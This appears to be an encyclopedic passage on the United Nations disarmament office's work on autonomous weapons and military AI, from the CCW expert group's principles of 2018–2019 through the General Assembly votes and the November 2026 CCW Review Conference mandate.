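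The AI chapter of the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) contains no such reassurance. Its first example of military AI is software that supports decisions in military operations. UNODA gives two paragraphs to data, because a system trained on biased or unrepresentative data may fail in a new setting. It also recommends governing a system from design to decommissioning, whereas the 2020 edition concentrated on the moment of attack.

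AI also appeared in the other chapters. In 2020 UNODA described malicious software that learns a network's normal patterns to avoid detection. In 2025 it added that jamming on the battlefield was pushing armies to put AI into drones so that the drones depend less on a radio link. It also warned that language models and protein design tools might reduce the expertise needed to develop biological weapons. By then UNODA was treating AI as relevant to nearly every kind of weapon in its portfolio, so the older question of whether a human decides to fire covered only part of the problem.

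### Working with engineers

Most AI research is civilian, so an office that deals only with defence ministries will miss many of the people who develop the technology. In the Agenda, Guterres compared them to the nuclear scientists who campaigned for disarmament after Hiroshima. UNODA's main effort to reach them is "Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security", a project funded by the European Union that UNODA runs with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

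The project is mostly about the misuse of civilian AI rather than weapons ordered by armies. UNODA explains in an event notice, *Doing Innovation Responsibly*, that civilian developers are often unaware of these risks or unsure what they can do about them. In the project's second year, the partners held workshops in Estonia, Portugal and Belgium, according to the UNODA yearbook. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) is meant to help developers judge during research whether irresponsible people could divert or misuse the results.

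Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer at UNODA, led work on responsible innovation with New York University, the University of Tokyo, Umeå University in Sweden and several universities in Singapore, according to his profile at ORF, an Indian think tank. He has also given evidence on AI to the British House of Lords.

This is sensible, small-scale work. Workshops and a handbook can make developers think about misuse earlier, but nobody is obliged to follow them, and it would be very hard to tell whether a developer had changed a design because of them.

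### The expert group and its 11 principles

Only governments could turn the commitment on human control into rules, and the forum for doing so was the CCW's new Group of Governmental Experts. The parties had planned its first session for August 2017 but cancelled it because several governments, notably Brazil, had not paid their share of the treaty's meeting costs. The group first met from 13 to 17 November, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill.

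A second session followed from 9 to 13 April 2018. Wareham (2018), a report by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, summarises each country's views. That week China announced that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them.

The group reached consensus on a report in each of its first three years. It agreed on ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018 and added one more in 2019. The first is that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States must check whether a new weapon is lawful, assess its risks, and consider safeguards against hacking and against terrorists acquiring it. States should not talk about machines as if they were people. Any new measures should not hamper peaceful technology,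 and the CCW is a suitable place to discuss them.

The principle added in 2019 comes closest to addressing the dispute over human control. It states that interaction between humans and machines "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. A government that wanted a human to approve every strike could accept that, and so could one that thought careful programming beforehand was enough. Military rivals agreed on the principles, but these mostly restated duties that states already had, and they did not define or prohibit autonomous weapons.

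### The arguments over a ban

Supporters of a ban rely heavily on three rules of humanitarian law. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions to limit that harm. In the Agenda, Guterres gave two reasons why a machine might fail to follow these rules. The first was that machines in 2018 were still far from making such judgments reliably, an argument that gets weaker as AI improves. The second, which he attributed to unnamed others, was that the law assumes human judgment and accountability, so no machine could satisfy it. This argument holds however good the software becomes, but only for governments that accept its premise.

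Other objections do not depend on how well the weapon works. Many people think it is wrong to give a machine the power to kill, whatever its error rate. Leaders might go to war more readily if they expected no casualties on their own side. UNODA warned in 2020 that the features that attract armies to autonomous systems also attract armed groups.

The objecting states held that existing law already covers these weapons, and that a new treaty might mean giving up real benefits. Machines do not get tired and can react faster than people. UNODA's 2020 report acknowledges that they may be able to do routine tasks with great accuracy, and Guterres accepted in the Agenda that technology might make some weapons more accurate and reduce harm to bystanders. The weapons were also still difficult to define, since a broad ban could cover the automatic guns that some warships already carry.

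The argument from precision is good but limited, because a weapon can hit its target exactly and still have selected the wrong person. Guided munitions already give armies much of this accuracy while a human picks the target, so opponents of a ban need to show that letting the weapon choose the target saves lives. That is plausible for a ship defending itself against missiles at sea, where there are few civilians and very little time, but much harder to believe in a crowded city.

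### The failure of December 2021

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021, was the obvious occasion to move from talks to negotiations. Guterres sent a message asking for an ambitious plan to restrict certain types of autonomous weapons. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, which Russia also opposed.

The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked progress towards legally binding rules, and that the conference failed to reflect eight years of work. The parties agreed only to continue the expert group, with ten days of meetings in 2022. Many governments wanted more, but decisions required consensus.

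### Serving governments and promoting a ban

UNODA supplied the staff for these talks while Secretary-General Guterres, to whom it answers, took a side in them. In March 2019 he told the expert group that international law should prohibit machines that can take lives without human involvement, which went well beyond the Agenda of the year before. He later asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant* (Global Issues, 2025) quotes him telling a UN meeting that there is "no place for lethal autonomous weapon systems in our world".

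UNODA, however, describes its job as supporting governments while they set norms and providing "objective, impartial" information. In its budget plan for 2026, it also says it will try to help member states reconcile their positions. Governments that oppose a treaty and governments that want one depend on the same staff for their documents and meetings.

But advocacy is part of the High Representative's job. Ban listed it among the post's functions in 2007, and some of Nakamitsu's predecessors made full use of it. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Kane recalled that she repeatedly pressed governments to move the subject into the First Committee, which she conceded was perhaps "over-ambitious".

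Guterres has made the case for a ban in his own name, while UNODA's technical reports have set out benefits as well as risks. The 2020 edition opens with a warning that efforts to govern new weapons should not hold back any state's economic growth. Neutral service can also help campaigners, as when Wareham compiled her summary of countries' views partly from statements that the CCW's support unit had posted publicly online.

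The two roles are harder to separate when one document serves both. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) describes a report by the Secretary-General that summarizes the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organizations and also contains his own call for urgent action. A state that disagreed with him would find its position summarized fairly and then opposed in the same report.

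Little evidence suggests that this advocacy caused the failure of 2021. The objecting states had their own military reasons, and UNODA has no vote. Strict silence would not have been entirely neutral either, because one government can block a decision in this forum, and delay suits those who want no new rules. The greater risk is probably that advocacy weakens the office's standing with the military powers, whose consent any useful treaty would need.

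UNODA's public message on autonomous weapons has closely followed that of Secretary-General Guterres. John Burroughs feared in 2007 that the office's mandate would come to depend on who was Secretary-General, but its formal mandate has not. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will be free to drop the call for a ban.

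## Autonomous weapons and military AI, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*. The treaty would ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. That October he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), repeated the deadline in a joint appeal to "urgently establish new international rules", according to Atlas of Wars, a website about armed conflicts. Only governments could open negotiations, either through the CCW in Geneva, which had had the subject on its agenda since 2013, or through the General Assembly in New York, which had never passed a resolution on it.

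### The votes in New York

Austria introduced the first such resolution that autumn, and the Assembly has taken up a new one every year since. The table shows the votes for, votes against and abstentions in the First Committee each autumn and in the full Assembly some weeks later.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
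| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | due in December |

The differences between the columns probably reflect attendance more than changes of mind. In 2024 five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes only in the second vote, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

The early resolutions were modest. In the first, the Assembly affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and asked Guterres for a report on governments' views, which he delivered in 2024. Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), mainly as a sign that most governments wanted new law. The second resolution went a little further by mandating talks in New York open to all UN members, as the group's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024)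 explains.

Ninety-six states attended those consultations in May 2025. That autumn's resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" and did not request a second round. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start treaty negotiations. The text did urge the CCW's parties to finish their own work "with a view to future negotiation". The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

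On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. Belarus, North Korea and Russia, the only opponents in 2024, voted against again, joined by the United States and Israel. China abstained. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported the result.

All of those five except North Korea are parties to the CCW, and any one of the four could have blocked the same text there under its consensus rule, but in the Assembly the majority outvoted them. Russia voted against the resolution that set up the New York consultations, and the consultations went ahead. They were also open to more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW.

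A majority in the Assembly can open treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Austria and its co-sponsors probably had this in mind when they used the yearly votes to pressure the CCW, where the main military powers take part, rather than try to replace it.

### AI in the military domain

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Much military AI instead analyses intelligence, plans supplies or recommends targets that an officer then approves. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover these uses, although some can be just as deadly. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites press reports that link military AI in general to serious harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran.

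The Netherlands and South Korea brought the wider subject of military AI to the First Committee in 2024. On 24 December the full Assembly adopted their text as resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from design to use, and asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views. He reported in 2025, and a second resolution that year provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Talks on military AI are at roughly the stage that talks on autonomous weapons had reached in 2014, when governments met to exchange views and had no text to work on.

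The UN's other AI bodies do not cover military uses. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on the UN's role in AI governance with the same limit. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Military AI therefore falls to the First Committee and, within the Secretariat, mainly to UNODA, though the office does not have sole charge of it. Governments also discuss it outside the UN, at a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023.

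### The elements of September 2026

In November 2023, two weeks after the First Committee's first vote, the CCW's parties gave their expert group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group would draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. It had until the 2026 Review Conference to finish. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, noted in his briefing for the New York consultations (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*) that it had never had a three-year mandate before.

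The group met for ten days a year. In den Bosch combined governments' proposals into a single draft, the "rolling text", and revised it from session to session. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Brazil had already said in September 2025, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year after that statement, more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

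Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal shortly before the last session, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The group adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* describes the result as a text defining such weapons, agreed by nearly 130 countries. The parties agreed on a description, which in den Bosch called a "working characterization". It covers a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and when to strike.

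Before the adoption, Robert in den Bosch stated for the record what the group understood an autonomous weapon to be, according to a United Nations transcript. The test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target themselves. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the machine decides which objects belong to it and attacks them, the weapon is autonomous. This fairly broad reading probably covers some systems that armies already own.

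The group also agreed on how to keep such weapons within the law:

- A responsible chain of human command has to govern their use.
- Users should limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the time and the area, and should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible.
- States should guard against biased data and against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.
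- Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to the machine.

The last point repeats one of the group's 11 principles from 2018 and 2019. The limits on target, time and area are more specific than anything in those principles, and they resemble what Article 36 proposed in 2014.

The group did not agree on what to ban. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained in a working paper that the elements mostly confirm general rules of humanitarian law. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

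Several governments explained their positions a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria said that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that another round of discussion alone would settle nothing. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control.

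Türkiye had been blunter before the adoption, saying it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, that "must" referred only to duties a state already had, and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument. Nobody objected to the text, but governments accepted it for different reasons and with different expectations of what would follow.

### The Review Conference

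The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had made a similar appeal three days earlier. UNODA organized the meeting, so its staff were again serving governments that Guterres was trying to persuade.

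Governments had proposed very different plans for the expert group. The table compares them with the final decision, using details reported by 日本時事新聞.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft by the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft by the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
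| Final decision | Instrument of unspecified nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of discussing them again first. The United States had already argued, in its paper of 4 November, that governments could put a non-binding document into practice without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It also held that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians.

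The American point about speed has some merit, since protocols take years to enter into force. But a non-binding document would be needed during a war, when states may find it inconvenient and can ignore it.

Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* halfway through the week. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also puts support at around 100 countries, and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The campaign's August figure of 130 includes every country that has ever backed a treaty, in any forum.

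Russia also blocked the formal opening of the conference over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Delegates spent the whole week in informal session. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the treaty was working, which is the main purpose of a review conference.

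The parties argued for hours over a few words, and the talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate", and the parties settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Rauf says they dropped "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used that Monday, because Russia insisted.

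### What the parties agreed

Press reports described the outcome quite differently. Deen's headline described the UN's attempt as hitting a dead end, while AFP described countries as opening a path towards a pact. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes an agreement to keep talking.

According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the adopted text, the parties endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to turn them into an instrument by consensus. The group will also consider whether humanitarian law needs developing and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will report in 2028, but the parties have not promised to adopt anything, so headlines about regulating killer robots "by 2028" are too hopeful.

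Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it was a "glass half full or half empty" and that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that promotes international law, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

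Nakamitsu has a point about procedure, because the group previously had to collect elements for an instrument and now has to write one. Even that change was in doubt during the week, and one diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result "could have been much worse".

The campaigners are closer to the truth on legal force. The parties deferred the question to a group that works by consensus, so the United States, Russia or Israel can each block a recommendation for a binding protocol. Supporters of a treaty can also block a non-binding text, but they would then have no text at all. This gives those who are content with existing law the stronger bargaining position.

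Guterres's deadline has passed, however it is interpreted. ABC News describes 2026 as his target for launching negotiations, which is less than he asked for in 2023, and governments have not formally launched them.

Supporters of a treaty have two ways around the veto. One is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a new protocol. The Secretary-General must then ask all the other parties for their views, and if a majority (65 of the 128) agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that accepted the draft elements as a basis for negotiations. That is one more than the majority required, but accepting a draft is much easier than voting to override Russia and the United States.

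The other way is to leave the UN framework, as governments did in the "Oslo process" that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Rauf expects the choice to depend on whether the next two years of work in the CCW produce anything.

### Money and leadership

Under the new mandate, the parties agreed to add one full-time post to the CCW's implementation support unit and estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700. These costs are small for governments, but the group's first session in 2017 was cancelled because of unpaid bills. The group next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.

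The UN is short of cash, largely because some members pay late or not in full, and in March 2025 Guterres started UN80, a programme of savings and mergers. The CCW's annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, but Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* gives a background other than the cash shortage. The meeting's president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, said that he had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short. The delegates still set the dates of the expert group's 2026 sessions and of the Review Conference.

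Nakamitsu was still High Representative when that conference ended, after nine and a half years. The next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027 and can keep or replace her. Of the last two Secretaries-General, Ban appointed Duarte six months after taking office, and Guterres announced Nakamitsu's appointment within three. If the next one acts as quickly, UNODA may have a new head before the expert group's second session of 2027 opens on 30 August.
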